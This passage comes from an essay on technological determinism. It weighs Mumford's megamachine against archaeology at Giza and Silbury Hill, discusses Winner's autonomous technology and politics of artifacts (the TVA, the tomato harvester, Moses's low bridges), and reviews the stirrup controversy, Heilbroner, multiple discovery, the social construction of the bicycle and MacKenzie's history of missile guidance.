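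Loeb thinks the bribe eventually turns into what he calls megatechnic blackmail. People join a social network because it offers them something, and once their friends are all on it, they stay because leaving would cut them off. This describes well how using a technology can stop being optional. The process requires no king or conspiracy, because each person who joins makes it harder for the next one to stay out.

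Mumford's own remedy would do little, however, if rewards have largely replaced belief in holding the megamachine together. He argued that the one lasting product of the ancient megamachine was a myth, the belief that such a machine is "absolutely irresistible" and, if nobody opposes it, "ultimately beneficent". Since belief held the machine together, people could escape by ceasing to believe. He wrote that the gates of the technocratic prison would open as soon as they chose to walk out. But a clerk who thinks the system is mad can still go to work because she needs the salary and the health insurance.

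A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained more bluntly in November 1970 that Mumford had no idea how to get rid of the system or what people would have to do afterwards. The reviewer also thought Mumford played down what the system had replaced. No pre-industrial society had abolished famine or acute poverty for long, and between 1867 and 1870 a chain of famines had stretched from India to Spain. Mumford's practical suggestions were modest compared with his diagnosis. He wanted cities redesigned for walking, childbirth with less hospital routine, and more work that depended on skill. He was fond of the astronaut John Glenn, who said "Now let man take over!" on landing in 1962, after flying his capsule by hand when the automatic controls failed.

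### Giza and Silbury Hill

Since Mumford wrote, archaeologists have found extensive physical evidence of the workforce he described as a megamachine. Mark Lehner's team has been excavating a town south of the pyramids since the late 1980s. They have uncovered bakeries, storehouses and long galleries that may have been barracks, along with the bones of enough cattle, sheep and goats to feed thousands of people. Most of these finds date from the two reigns that produced the later Giza pyramids, so they are indirect evidence about the Great Pyramid. Nearby, Zahi Hawass excavated a cemetery where workers and overseers were buried in their own tombs. Some of the skeletons have broken bones that had been set and had healed.

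Estimates of the workforce now usually fall between about 10,000 and 30,000 people at a time, far below Mumford's 100,000. His figure goes back to the Greek historian Herodotus, and he used it both as a yearly total, with farmers working in quarterly shifts, and as the number working at any one time. If each shift served for one quarter, only 25,000 worked at a time, which agrees with the archaeologists' estimates. But the machine would then have had 2,500 horsepower, less than a single large diesel locomotive, rather than 10,000.

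The best evidence on how the work was organized comes from papyri that Pierre Tallet's team found in 2013 at Wadi al-Jarf, an ancient harbour on the Red Sea. They include the logbook of Merer, an inspector who led a crew of perhaps forty men near the end of the reign of Khufu, the king buried in the Great Pyramid. For months the crew carried limestone by boat from the quarries at Tura to Giza, making two or three round trips every ten days. Merer noted where they loaded and where they spent each night, and he reported to an office under the king's half-brother. Other sheets record deliveries of food. The papyri document the kind of scribes and chain of command that Mumford described.

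The evidence fits Mumford's picture of the workers less well. He described minds "trained in obedience to the letter" and thought the builders would have felt at home on an assembly line. But Merer's crew also worked at the harbour on the Red Sea, so its men were not limited to a single motion like machine parts. Mumford mentioned the gang names that workers painted on the blocks, such as "Vigorous Gang", but only to show that the gang leaders could read written orders. Other gangs called themselves the Friends of Khufu and the Drunkards of Menkaure, which sound more like rival teams than machine parts. Most of the men were probably still conscripts, though conscripts could eat well and be proud of their gangs.

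The history of Egypt after the pyramids also counts against Mumford's account of how the machine broke down. He wrote that a shattering revolt came soon after the Great Pyramid, when the kings had reached the limit of their power, but the state lasted more than three centuries longer. Mumford himself quotes an official of Pepi I who led an army drawn from towns and villages all over Egypt about two hundred years after Khufu. When the kingdom did break up, drought and the growing power of provincial governors may have mattered as much as a loss of faith.

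Silbury Hill in Wiltshire is a different kind of evidence against his claim that only a divine king could accomplish such work. Farmers with stone and antler tools built this mound of chalk and earth, about 130 feet high, around 2400 BC. The blogger criticalmaas, in *No True Scotland*, cites it as a huge project in a society without prominent hierarchy, as part of a wider argument that societies have taken very different technical paths. He also lists fish-trap walls that settled hunter-gatherers built in France. Mumford liked to compare the pyramids with space rockets, and in 1974 the archaeologist Richard Atkinson made the same comparison for Silbury, estimating that the hill took at least as large a share of its builders' output as the space programme was then taking of America's.

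Silbury is about as big as the smallest of the three main pyramids at Giza but only a tenth as big as the Great Pyramid. Its builders seem to have added to it in many stages over several generations, and a heap of chalk, unlike a pyramid, does not need level foundations or straight sides. They may also have had chiefs. Archaeologists have found no palace or royal tomb there, but Colin Renfrew argued in the 1970s that monuments on this scale pointed to chiefdoms. He may have been right, but it would be circular to infer a chief from the hill and then use the hill to prove that large projects need chiefs.

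### The theory without the god-king

Silbury suggests that people can build on a very large scale without a king if they take their time. Khufu's officials had perhaps 25 years to place more than two million blocks accurately, and they seem to have needed something like Merer's logbook and the offices it went to. So Mumford's central idea survives in a narrower form. A way of organizing people can itself be a technology, and written records let a few officials direct thousands of workers they never meet.

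Mumford's idea of the bribe, that people accept the megamachine in return for its rewards, also holds up, and the practice may be much older than he thought. If the pyramid builders had meat, medical care and a tomb near their king, then rewards helped hold together the first megamachine as well as the modern one.

Mumford's point about disobedience is the part of his theory that depends least on Egyptian numbers. A ruler who needs people's labour has to keep them fed and more or less willing. Around 1157 BC, the men who cut the royal tombs near Thebes stopped work because their grain was late, and after several protests officials delivered it. A contractor with bulldozers and power shovels needs far fewer workers and so has less to fear from a strike. Mumford wrote in 1964 that automation had already overcome rulers' dependence on willing workers. This was premature, as about 400,000 workers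 walked out at General Motors in the autumn of 1970 and stopped most of its American production for two months.

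## Winner on autonomous technology and the politics of artifacts, 1977–1999

The strikers at General Motors could stop production because the company still needed their labour. In December 1964 Mario Savio had urged Berkeley students to stop a different machine, meaning the university and the interests it served. Langdon Winner was a student there and later traced his interest in technology to that speech. He also saw a difficulty in it, because people may have to oppose institutions they are fond of.

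In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) divided the fear that technology was out of control into several claims. New technologies have effects that nobody chose, which he called drift. They also need other technologies to work, which he called the technological imperative. He defined reverse adaptation as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". Technical systems can also become so complex that nobody understands them or can answer for what they do.

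### Snowmobiles and spare hearts

Winner's best example of drift comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s they began to replace skis and sledges with snowmobiles. They could then round up the reindeer in a single operation, so they no longer stayed close to the herds through the winter, and tame animals turned wild. The herds shrank, possibly because being chased by snowmobiles strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines, and some sold their animals and gave up herding. A community that had been fairly equal soon had clear winners and losers. The Skolts chose none of these changes when they adopted snowmobiles to herd faster.

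Drift resembles Bimber's unintended-consequences sense of determinism, but Winner adds that modern societies partly want it. People expect a new technology to do more than its inventors planned, and they accept the harms for the sake of benefits they can't yet name. Nobody could have listed all the uses of the computer in advance, and a government that insisted on such a list would have prevented most of them.

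Drift is also a problem for the theory that interest groups protect their members in a democracy. People organize once they know of a threat, but the Skolt families who lost their herds learned of theirs too late. Winner conceded that planners could have foreseen many harms, such as rising noise in cities. In those cases drift is partly a failure to look for harms, which a government can address.

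The technological imperative concerns what a technology requires, rather than what it causes. Winner remarks that there was no shortage of hearts until surgeons could transplant them, and then patients needed donors. Anyone who chooses a technology to achieve a result must also supply what that technology requires. A country that chooses cars needs refineries, roads and repair shops, and people will think anyone who opposes all of these is foolish or mad. Governments that want industry may even reorganize their countries' schools and customs before the factories arrive.

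The word "must" is conditional here. A country that wants heart transplants needs donors, but it can ask each family for permission or presume consent, and it can spend more on preventing heart disease. Winner accepts that a choice starts the chain, but he says less about the choices that remain at each later step.

### Reverse adaptation at the Tennessee Valley Authority

One of Winner's examples of reverse adaptation is the American college entrance test. Computers could mark multiple-choice answers but not essays, so the tests did not measure writing. As a result, schools spent less time teaching it, although nobody had decided that writing no longer mattered.

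Winner thought large organizations had a particular reason to behave this way. Galbraith had described how firms that plan years ahead reduce uncertainty by controlling their markets. Winner argued that the public's goals are another source of uncertainty, so an organization has reason to control those too. He described five ways of doing it, with examples from several industries and agencies. The history of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) includes something close to all five. Congress created the TVA as a federal agency in 1933 to improve navigation, control floods and sell power from its dams.

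A large system may control its markets. In 1939 TVA and local towns bought out the main private power company in Tennessee. TVA also signed long contracts requiring local distributors to buy all their electricity from it.

A large technical system may control the politicians and officials who are supposed to regulate it. Winner pointed to regulatory commissions dominated by the companies they regulated. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) did not need to win over a state commission, because its own board set its rates. From 1959 it could also sell bonds to pay for power stations, so it no longer had to ask Congress for the money.

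An organization that has done its original job may look for a new mission to match its abilities. Winner's example was NASA, which followed the moon landings with proposals for a space shuttle and colonies on asteroids, partly to keep its engineers together. By the 1960s TVA had dammed most of the good sites in its valley but still employed experienced dam builders. It proposed the Tellico Dam, which would have no generators of its own. TVA justified the project largely by the recreation and new town it hoped to bring to the lakeside. In 1978 the Supreme Court halted the dam to protect a small fish, the snail darter. A cabinet-level committee then refused to exempt the project, and one member, the economist Charles Schultze, said it was not worth finishing even though it was 95 per cent complete. Congress exempted it anyway in 1979.

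Large systems may also create the needs they serve. In the 1930s many farms near TVA's dams had no electric appliances, so an agency run by TVA's directors helped households borrow money to buy electric stoves, refrigerators and water heaters. Like Galbraith, Winner did not call such needs false, but he thought they could not serve as an independent check on a power company that had helped create them.

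Finally, a system may find a crisis that justifies its growth. Around 1970 TVA expected demand for electricity to go on rising about as fast as it had since the war, and it eventually planned seventeen nuclear reactors to avoid a shortage. Winner thought organizations could make such a case without lying, because they hold most of the information and outsiders can't easily check whether insulating houses would cost less than building a reactor. He noticed that some power companies were advertising luxury appliances while warning the public about an energy crisis.

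The reactors also show the limits of the theory. Demand grew far more slowly than TVA had forecast, partly because its prices rose, and by 1984 it had cancelled eight of the reactors. TVA could encourage people to use electricity but could not be sure they would, just as Ford could not be sure people would buy the Edsel.

Winner claimed that whoever controlled such a system, capitalist or proletarian, would have to take approximately the same steps to maintain it. The evidence from TVA is mixed. David Freeman, whom President Carter appointed to the board in 1977, promoted interest-free loans for insulation and postponed several reactors, so a change of leader seems to have mattered. But falling forecasts would have pushed any chairman in the same direction. And although Freeman had been willing to consider alternatives to Tellico, TVA closed the dam's gates under him in November 1979.

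Winner said these patterns were not universal, and a few good cases can't show how common they are. He suggested measuring how much of the federal budget went to goals the public had chosen and how much went to goals that existing systems had produced, but did not try it. Sorting the spending would be difficult, because many voters in Tennessee wanted the dam.

### Ellul without the central state

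Winner took a great deal from Ellul, including the ideas that techniques depend on one another and that people apply the standard of efficiency far outside the workplace. He also agreed that human desires and decisions play a part at every step. But Ellul expected all these techniques to end up under a single state, because only the state could coordinate them. Winner disagreed because he thought organizations that had learned to control their surroundings would be strong enough to resist central control, and that large systems mostly gave the state orders. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, resisted the government even though it was part of it.

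For the same reason, Winner did not expect a small elite of technicians to rule. A senator who knows nothing about aircraft design can see that cancelling a bomber would eliminate jobs in Seattle, and will probably vote to keep it without any engineer's advice. This account improves on Ellul's by explaining why experts often seem to get their way even when politicians make the decisions. It also implies that technology is less fully autonomous, because separate systems compete for money and a legislature can sometimes use their rivalry to gain some control over them.

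### Nobody knew the setting

Winner also claimed that complexity weakens people's ability to act and to take responsibility. Most people can't repair the devices they depend on, and experts usually understand only their own part of a large system. When something goes wrong, everyone involved may be able to say truthfully that they did their job.

The blackout of 9 November 1965 illustrates this. A relay at a power station near Niagara Falls disconnected a line that was carrying a safe load. The power shifted to neighbouring lines, which disconnected in turn, and within minutes about 30 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern United States had no electricity. Engineers had set the relay two years earlier, when loads were lower, and the plant's operators did not know the setting. The failure spread through connections that utilities had built so that they could help one another in an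 emergency.

Still, investigators found the relay within a week, and the utilities later set up a council to coordinate their networks. The blackout is good evidence that nobody understood the system while it was failing, but it is not good evidence that the system was impossible to understand.

### Technology as legislation

Winner argued that a technology's builders have already settled many of the most interesting questions by the time people ask whether they are using it well. He concluded that technology is a kind of legislation. A motorway network influences where people live and work for decades, as a major law might, but few citizens debate it as they would a constitution. He read Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* in this light, arguing that Victor Frankenstein's fault was abandoning the creature without giving it a place among people, rather than making it.

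Winner proposed that the people who will live with a technology should help plan it. He thought they should prefer technologies that non-experts can understand, that are easy to change, and that do not make their users too dependent. These standards are sensible but can conflict with others. A village well is easier to understand than a city's water system, but people who drink from the well may be more likely to catch cholera.

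Winner thought people had forgotten what their systems did to them, so he also proposed dismantling some of these systems to learn their effects. He called this epistemological Luddism, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, though he rarely meant smashing anything. People might agree to give up a device for a time, or delay repairing a system that had broken down, and then study how they lived without it.

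New Yorkers had already taken part in such an experiment by accident. In February 1975 a fire at a telephone exchange cut off a large area of Manhattan for about three weeks. Researchers who interviewed residents afterwards found that many had felt isolated, though some had found life less hectic. These findings are useful and would have been hard to get any other way, but a three-week outage in a city built around telephones doesn't show what life would be like if nobody had a telephone. Losing service can also be dangerous for anyone who needs an ambulance, so a deliberate experiment should put only volunteers at risk.

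### The tomato harvester and the bomb

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) turned from large systems to particular artifacts. He argued that an artifact can be political in two ways. Its design may settle a dispute in a community, or the artifact may require or strongly favour a certain kind of authority.

The mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s, is an example of a device that settled a dispute. It cuts the plants and shakes off the fruit, and later models sort the fruit electronically. Breeders had to produce tomatoes tough enough to survive this. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could afford one. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, though output rose. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000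 jobs.

Winner cited two researchers, William Friedland and Amy Barton, who cleared the machine's developers of any intention to harm small farmers or pickers. But he thought the deck had been "stacked long in advance", because the university's research had for years suited the needs of large growers. The machine was not the only cause of the lost jobs. Growers had relied on Mexican workers under a government scheme that Congress ended in 1964, and most bought harvesters soon afterwards. A harvester cheap enough for small farms might have kept more growers in business without saving the pickers' jobs.

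Winner's clearest example of a device that requires authority is the atomic bomb. A country that has one needs a strict chain of command to control it, whatever its form of government. He compared this with Friedrich Engels's argument that workers in a cotton mill would have to obey someone even if they owned it, because a mill has to keep fixed hours and settle questions quickly. The bomb is the better example because losing control of it could destroy a city, which is far worse than losing some of a mill's output.

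Authority over a device also need not extend to the whole society. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) notes that Winner separated conditions internal to the working of a technology from those outside it. A ship may need a captain even if its home port is governed democratically. Winner hoped that democracies could stop the secrecy around nuclear weapons from spreading into the rest of politics. Nuclear weapons require discipline, but governments have some choice over how to arrange the chain of command. During the Cold War, the crew of a British missile submarine could launch without a code from London, whereas American bomber crews needed codes to arm their weapons.

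### The bridges to Jones Beach

The essay's most famous example takes up only a few paragraphs. Winner wrote that about two hundred overpasses on Long Island were unusually low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks from the 1920s on, had supposedly ordered them built that way to keep buses off his parkways. Poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly relied on buses, would have trouble reaching places such as Jones Beach, the large public beach Moses had created.

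Winner took the story of the low bridges from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974). Joerges found that Caro's case for Moses's intention rested on two interviews, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a planner who had noticed the low bridges decades later and measured one with a yardstick. Joerges added that parkways across the United States already excluded buses and lorries, so Moses didn't need a physical barrier. Higher bridges would also have cost more, and people could reach the beaches by ordinary roads. In a 1951 report, Moses even complained that an 80-cent fare was keeping low-income families away.

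These objections weaken the story but do not refute it. Shapiro had told Caro that Moses expected later politicians to lift the ban on buses, and that a law is easier to change than a bridge. If so, Moses had a reason to build low bridges even with the ban in place. He had also vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach. In 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella found that bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway had about a foot less clearance than those on similar parkways north of the city. This suggests that Moses did something unusual, though it doesn't show why. It seems fairly likely that he wanted to keep buses out, but the claim that he did it because of race depends much more on what people remembered about him.

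Woolgar and Cooper (1999) answered Joerges in the same issue with *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*. They had found a timetable for buses to Jones Beach. Berry (2015) recalled on a mailing list for historians of computing that they had thought of publishing it alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". A modern timetable can't show what buses could do in the 1930s, or which roads they took, and Woolgar and Cooper did not rest their case on it. They called the story an urban legend that no evidence could settle, and thought scholars should study how people told it. Winner had attacked this style of argument, known as constructivism, in 1993.

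In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) replied that he had not claimed to give the final truth about Moses either. He objected mainly to the idea that the power of things comes from their material form. He thought this power came from the rules about who may use them and from the people with the authority to make those rules. On this view, the ban on buses mattered more than the height of the bridges.

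Winner's argument does not depend on the bridges. His essay includes another case of deliberate design, the moulding machines that Cyrus McCormick's son installed at his Chicago reaper factory in the 1880s. They made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled men could operate them, so he could get rid of the skilled workers who had organized a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, when the union was gone. The historian James Sumner, in the discussion that Berry joined, thought nuclear power made a stronger case than the bridges, because it needs a central government able to police it.

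The harvester's effect doesn't depend on anyone's intentions either, and the same is true of the steps and narrow doors that kept disabled people out of public buildings. Winner attributed these barriers mostly to long neglect. They are also a good answer to Joerges, because a woman in a wheelchair may have the legal right to use a library and still be unable to get up the steps.

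## Historians and sociologists against determinism, 1962–2008

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White Jr. argued that the stirrup had produced feudalism. By feudalism he meant the arrangement in which a lord granted land to a vassal, who in return swore loyalty and fought for him on horseback. The claim is a good test case for determinism because historians could check it step by step.

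### Riding without stirrups

Gans (2002) and Hemming have each written a history of the dispute called *The Great Stirrup Controversy*. The dispute goes back to 1887, when Heinrich Brunner proposed that feudalism was a side effect of the Franks' turn to heavy cavalry, which he thought they had needed to fight Muslim armies from Spain. According to a course essay on MIT OpenCourseWare (2016), White doubted that this threat would have led a ruler to reorganize a whole society and risk losing the Church's support, so he looked for another cause.

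White thought that the stirrup reached the Franks in the early eighth century and that their ruler, Charles Martel, saw its value in the 730s. Stirrups braced a rider's feet, so he could clamp a lance under his arm and strike with the weight of a galloping horse instead of only the strength of his arm. Martel therefore wanted cavalry, but White estimated that equipping one horseman cost as much as twenty oxen. Martel paid for it by granting his men land, much of it taken from the Church, and his successors spread the arrangement across much of Europe.

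Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton accused White of "technical determinism" in a 1963 review. The online article *Great Stirrup Controversy* quotes their main objection, that the stirrup made new methods "possible, not inevitable". The Anglo-Saxons, for example, knew about stirrups but fought the Normans on foot at Hastings.

White himself had said something similar. You On AI's *Lynn White Jr* quotes his remark that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". He also thought that technical change had social causes. In a 1973 address to the American Historical Association, he traced the growth of invention in medieval Europe to a belief that technological progress was part of God's will. In MacKenzie's terms, White thought that machines made history but rejected the idea that technical change was autonomous.

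Evidence damaged White's theory more than the charge of determinism did. In 1970 Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach separately published evidence from early medieval sources that contradicted most steps in his argument. Later historians pointed out that no picture shows stirrups in western Europe until about a century after Martel. The Bayeux Tapestry, from around 1080, still shows Norman riders throwing their lances or stabbing overhand. Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, rebuilt a Roman cavalry saddle with four horns that held the rider in place, and the historian Ann Hyland tried one on her own horse. They showed that a rider could thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups.

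Hemming separates the claim about the rider's seat, which this test disproved, from the harder question of whether changes in military equipment helped create feudal society. Historians still debate that question. Whitney (2019) writes in *Lynn White's "Roots" and Medieval Technology and Social Change* that specialists toned down White's more extreme claims about the speed of medieval invention but kept his view that the period was technically dynamic.

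### Heilbroner's grand avenue

Heilbroner asked what devices do to society, as White had, but also why they appear in the order they do. In 1967 he argued that technical progress follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", on which a society must pass through the age of the hand-mill before it can reach the steam-mill, and through the age of electricity before it can reach nuclear power. He said he knew of no empirical studies of the question, but offered three kinds of evidence that made his view plausible without proving it.

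Robert Heilbroner's "Do Machines Make History?" (1967) offered three pieces of evidence suggesting that technology develops in a fixed sequence. First, several people often make the same invention at about the same time, so they are probably working along a common frontier of knowledge rather than picking ideas at random. Second, technology does not leap ahead of existing knowledge. Nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700, for example. Third, technology seemed predictable, because many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what it could do twenty-five or even fifty years later.

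He also gave two reasons for expecting technologies to appear in a sequence. People can't build what nobody yet understands, and they need industries able to make the parts. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-driven device in the first century AD. But when James Watt and Matthew Boulton set out to sell steam engines in the 1770s, they still had great difficulty getting a piston to fit its cylinder, and they needed the ironmaster John Wilkinson, who had invented a better way to bore cannon.

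These arguments show that inventions have prerequisites, which is a weaker claim than that they follow a single path. An article in the magazine Asterisk describes a "historical tech tree", a timeline of more than 1,550 technologies linking each to the earlier ones it grew out of. Its maker accepts the complaint that tech trees in video games make history look predetermined, but replies that real inventions do descend from earlier ones. Both can be right, because if one invention makes three others possible, and none of the three needs the others, people can make the three in six different orders.

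People can also leave the prerequisites for an invention unused for centuries. Craftsmen in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. By then Europeans had been building mechanical clocks for several decades.

Predictability is the weakest of the three. A scientist's willingness to make a forecast doesn't make it accurate, as the *L'Express* predictions for 2000 showed. Heilbroner himself cited a catalogue of such mistakes.

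### A list of 148 coincidences

Heilbroner's evidence about simultaneous invention came from sociologists. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) had listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. In *The theory of multiples*, Goforth explains one of the best-known cases, in which four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. Telescope lenses had just become good enough to show small details on the sun, and Copernicus had given astronomers a new reason to look at it.

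In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton counted 261 cases of multiple discovery, in which people independently make the same discovery. He noted that people had been independently discovering this pattern since at least the early nineteenth century, as the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are working on the problem. Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, saying that almost every significant new technology was invented independently by two or more teams at nearly the same time.

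Merton even thought that discoveries made by only one person were the ones that needed explaining. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, he reasoned that scientists race to publish because they know someone else will make the same discovery, so a discovery with one author is usually one that others would have made too if the winner hadn't published first. This may often be true. But if a second discoverer confirms the theory, and a missing one is assumed to have given up, no list of discoveries could count against it.

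A list like Ogburn and Thomas's proves that different people can have the same idea, but it can't show how often they do, because nobody counted the inventions that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to estimate the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already anticipated their current project. If the scientists surveyed were on average halfway through their projects, about 2.5 per cent of projects would eventually be anticipated. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their results in a shared database before publication. Researchers used it to look for teams that had unknowingly worked on the same protein, and found them for 2.9 per cent of proteins. Judging by the number of rival claims to the same invention that American patent officials ruled on, simultaneous invention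 would affect only about 0.02 per cent of patents.

If the chance of someone else making a particular discovery is *p* each year, the chance that nobody makes it in twenty years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. When *p* is 2 to 3 per cent, this is between 54 and 67 per cent, so most discoveries would have no second discoverer for at least two decades. When *p* is 10 per cent, it falls to 12 per cent.

Clancy thinks important ideas may be closer to the higher figure, because more people pursue them. The most popular group of proteins in the database attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. The 10 per cent is only his illustration, though, and the formula assumes the chance stays the same every year. Patent records also omit everyone who looked up an existing patent and dropped the idea.

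Simultaneous inventors may also be less independent than they look. The four astronomers lived in Europe, used the same new instrument and knew the same dispute about Copernicus, so their agreement doesn't show what people in a different civilization would have found. Wars offer a better test. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides could no longer easily read one another's journals, and the topics of their papers drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for twenty years on a problem that nobody he asked in America could help with. When he could ask a Soviet mathematician, he learned that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

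Clancy concludes that if the main body of technical knowledge were lost, it would probably develop again, but its branches might differ. He argues in a longer essay, *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, that policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details of inventions, while major kinds of technology would tend to appear eventually. That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, and it supports a much looser version of Heilbroner's avenue.

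### Machines and markets

Heilbroner was more cautious about what machines do to society. A steam-powered factory needs workers who arrive at fixed hours and managers to supervise them. But the Soviet Union had similar factories and no capitalists, so he thought Marx should have said that the steam-mill produces society with the industrial manager. He ended the 1967 essay by limiting the problem to "high capitalism and low socialism", the period when societies had released the forces of technical change but had barely begun to control them.

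He returned to the question in 1994, in an essay for Smith and Leo Marx's collection, and argued that technology changes society through the market economy. If a new loom halves the cost of weaving cloth, its owner lowers his prices, his rivals have to buy the loom or close, and hand-weavers look for other work. None of them wants to transform society, but they all respond to prices in fairly predictable ways. On a medieval manor, where custom fixed most people's work and dues, a cheaper method might have changed very little.

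The revision gives determinism a mechanism, the competitive pressure that Veblen had described. It also makes determinism conditional, because laws create and limit markets. A government that pays the hand-weavers or taxes the loom can change the loom's effects. Heilbroner had already described a case where the conditions were missing. French and English manufacturers tried making goods from interchangeable parts before the Americans did, but governments and customers gave them little support. The system succeeded in the United States, where labour was expensive, guilds were absent and the government funded the work.

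### Whose bicycle?

Markets can't explain why people prefer one design to another. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker proposed a method for studying these preferences, the social construction of technology. They insisted that scholars should explain successful designs the same way as failed ones. People have to agree on what a design is supposed to do before they can judge which one works better, so "it worked better" can't by itself explain why a design won.

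Pinch and Bijker's example was the penny-farthing, the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel took the rider further with each turn. It also put him high above the road, and hitting a stone could send him over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker began by identifying the relevant social groups, meaning people who share an understanding of what a device is. Athletic young men saw the penny-farthing as fast and thrilling, and the danger was part of the appeal. Many women and older men saw it as unsafe and would not ride it, and a long skirt made riding it nearly impossible.

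Pinch and Bijker called this difference interpretive flexibility. It affects design because each group wants engineers to solve its own problem. Racers wanted larger wheels, while people who were afraid of falling wanted smaller ones, or a tricycle.

The argument ends in what they called closure, when the groups stop disagreeing and one design becomes normal. Sometimes advertisers persuade people that a problem has gone away, as when the makers of a lower bicycle promised almost complete safety. At other times people find that a design solves a different problem. John Dunlop introduced his air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration, and many people thought the tyre ugly. Then riders using it began to win races, and racers wanted it for speed. By the late 1890s nearly everyone agreed that a bicycle had two low wheels of similar size, a chain and air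 tyres.

The bicycle case refutes the idea that engineers were always moving towards the modern design. In the 1870s, which machine was best depended on whom it was for. The groups' eventual agreement on one design is less of a problem for determinists. A chain lets a small wheel turn faster than the pedals, so the new bicycle could be both fast and safe, and groups that wanted different things could all prefer it. Their agreement could not have made the bicycle fast and safe if the chain had kept slipping.

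A later episode fits Pinch and Bijker better. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure rode a recumbent, a bicycle that the rider pedals lying back, and broke the record for distance covered in an hour. The following year the sport's governing body excluded recumbents from races, and most people went on riding upright bicycles.

### Why missiles became more accurate

Technical change often looks most determined when engineers improve the same feature for decades. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter called such patterns "natural trajectories". MacKenzie examined one in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance for which he interviewed many of the designers. A guided missile carries gyroscopes and accelerometers that measure its movements, so it can calculate its position without outside signals that an enemy might jam. The first American Minuteman missiles,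 in 1962, typically missed by roughly two kilometres, and the MX missile of 1986 by about a hundred metres.

MacKenzie argued that missiles became more accurate because particular people wanted accuracy and persuaded others to pay for it. Charles Stark Draper, whose laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed many of the guidance instruments, promoted accuracy throughout his career. Air Force officers needed it because they planned to destroy Soviet missiles in their underground silos. The Navy at first needed much less accuracy, because it intended its Polaris missiles mainly to threaten retaliation against cities.

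MacKenzie's best evidence comes from civil aviation. Airliners used the same kind of guidance, but airlines were content with an error of about one nautical mile for each hour of flight. Once manufacturers could achieve that, they competed on reliability and cost. Accuracy therefore improved steadily for one set of customers and not for another, even though the physics was the same.

MacKenzie concluded that a technological trajectory can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. If officers expect more accurate missiles in ten years, they fund the research and assume that their enemies are doing the same. Engineers work on accuracy because that work is funded, and firms that doubt the forecast lose contracts. The missiles become more accurate, which makes the improvement look inevitable. A forecast may therefore come true only because people acted on it, which also undermines Heilbroner's argument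 from predictability.

But belief and money are not always enough. The United States spent about fifteen years and $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Its supporters had been just as confident, but they never found a good way to make a reactor light enough to fly and still shield the crew from it.

### People with no say

In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), Winner accused the constructivists of explaining where technologies come from while ignoring how they affect people. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant. A study of the tomato harvester might cover the engineers, plant breeders and large growers, all of whom influenced the design. The pickers who lost their jobs had no influence on it, so a researcher looking only for people who shaped the machine could leave them out. That researcher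 would also miss any design that nobody with money was willing to consider.

Winner also objected that constructivists avoided judging whether a technology was good or bad. His point about excluded groups is stronger, but it is a criticism of how people use the method, since Pinch and Bijker did count women who could not ride the penny-farthing as a relevant group. The neglect of consequences is harder to fix, because their method stops at closure, when many of the effects that worried Winner begin.

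In 2008 Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology studies, complained instead that her colleagues had declared determinism dead even though managers still said new technology required job cuts and politicians still told voters that their country had to adapt or fall behind. She argued that scholars should study why people talk and act this way, and admitted that scholars themselves often fall back on determinism when they explain events.

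Others have also found that determinism persists. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative, and that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing. Hemming found a 2021 edition of a respected student textbook that still attributes vassalage to the stirrup. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that influential people's belief in determinism has real consequences whether or not technology drives history. MacKenzie's missiles are an example of such consequences, which give people a reason to act as if determinism were true but don't make it true.

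### Refuted, or only out of fashion

The historians refuted the claim that a device can produce a particular kind of society by itself. The stirrup did not do this, and neither did the steam-mill, which served Soviet managers as well as capitalists. Heilbroner's claim that technology advances along a single avenue also fails if it means that inventions must come in a fixed order. Pinch, Bijker and MacKenzie showed that even the goal of an improvement can depend on who pays for it or uses it.

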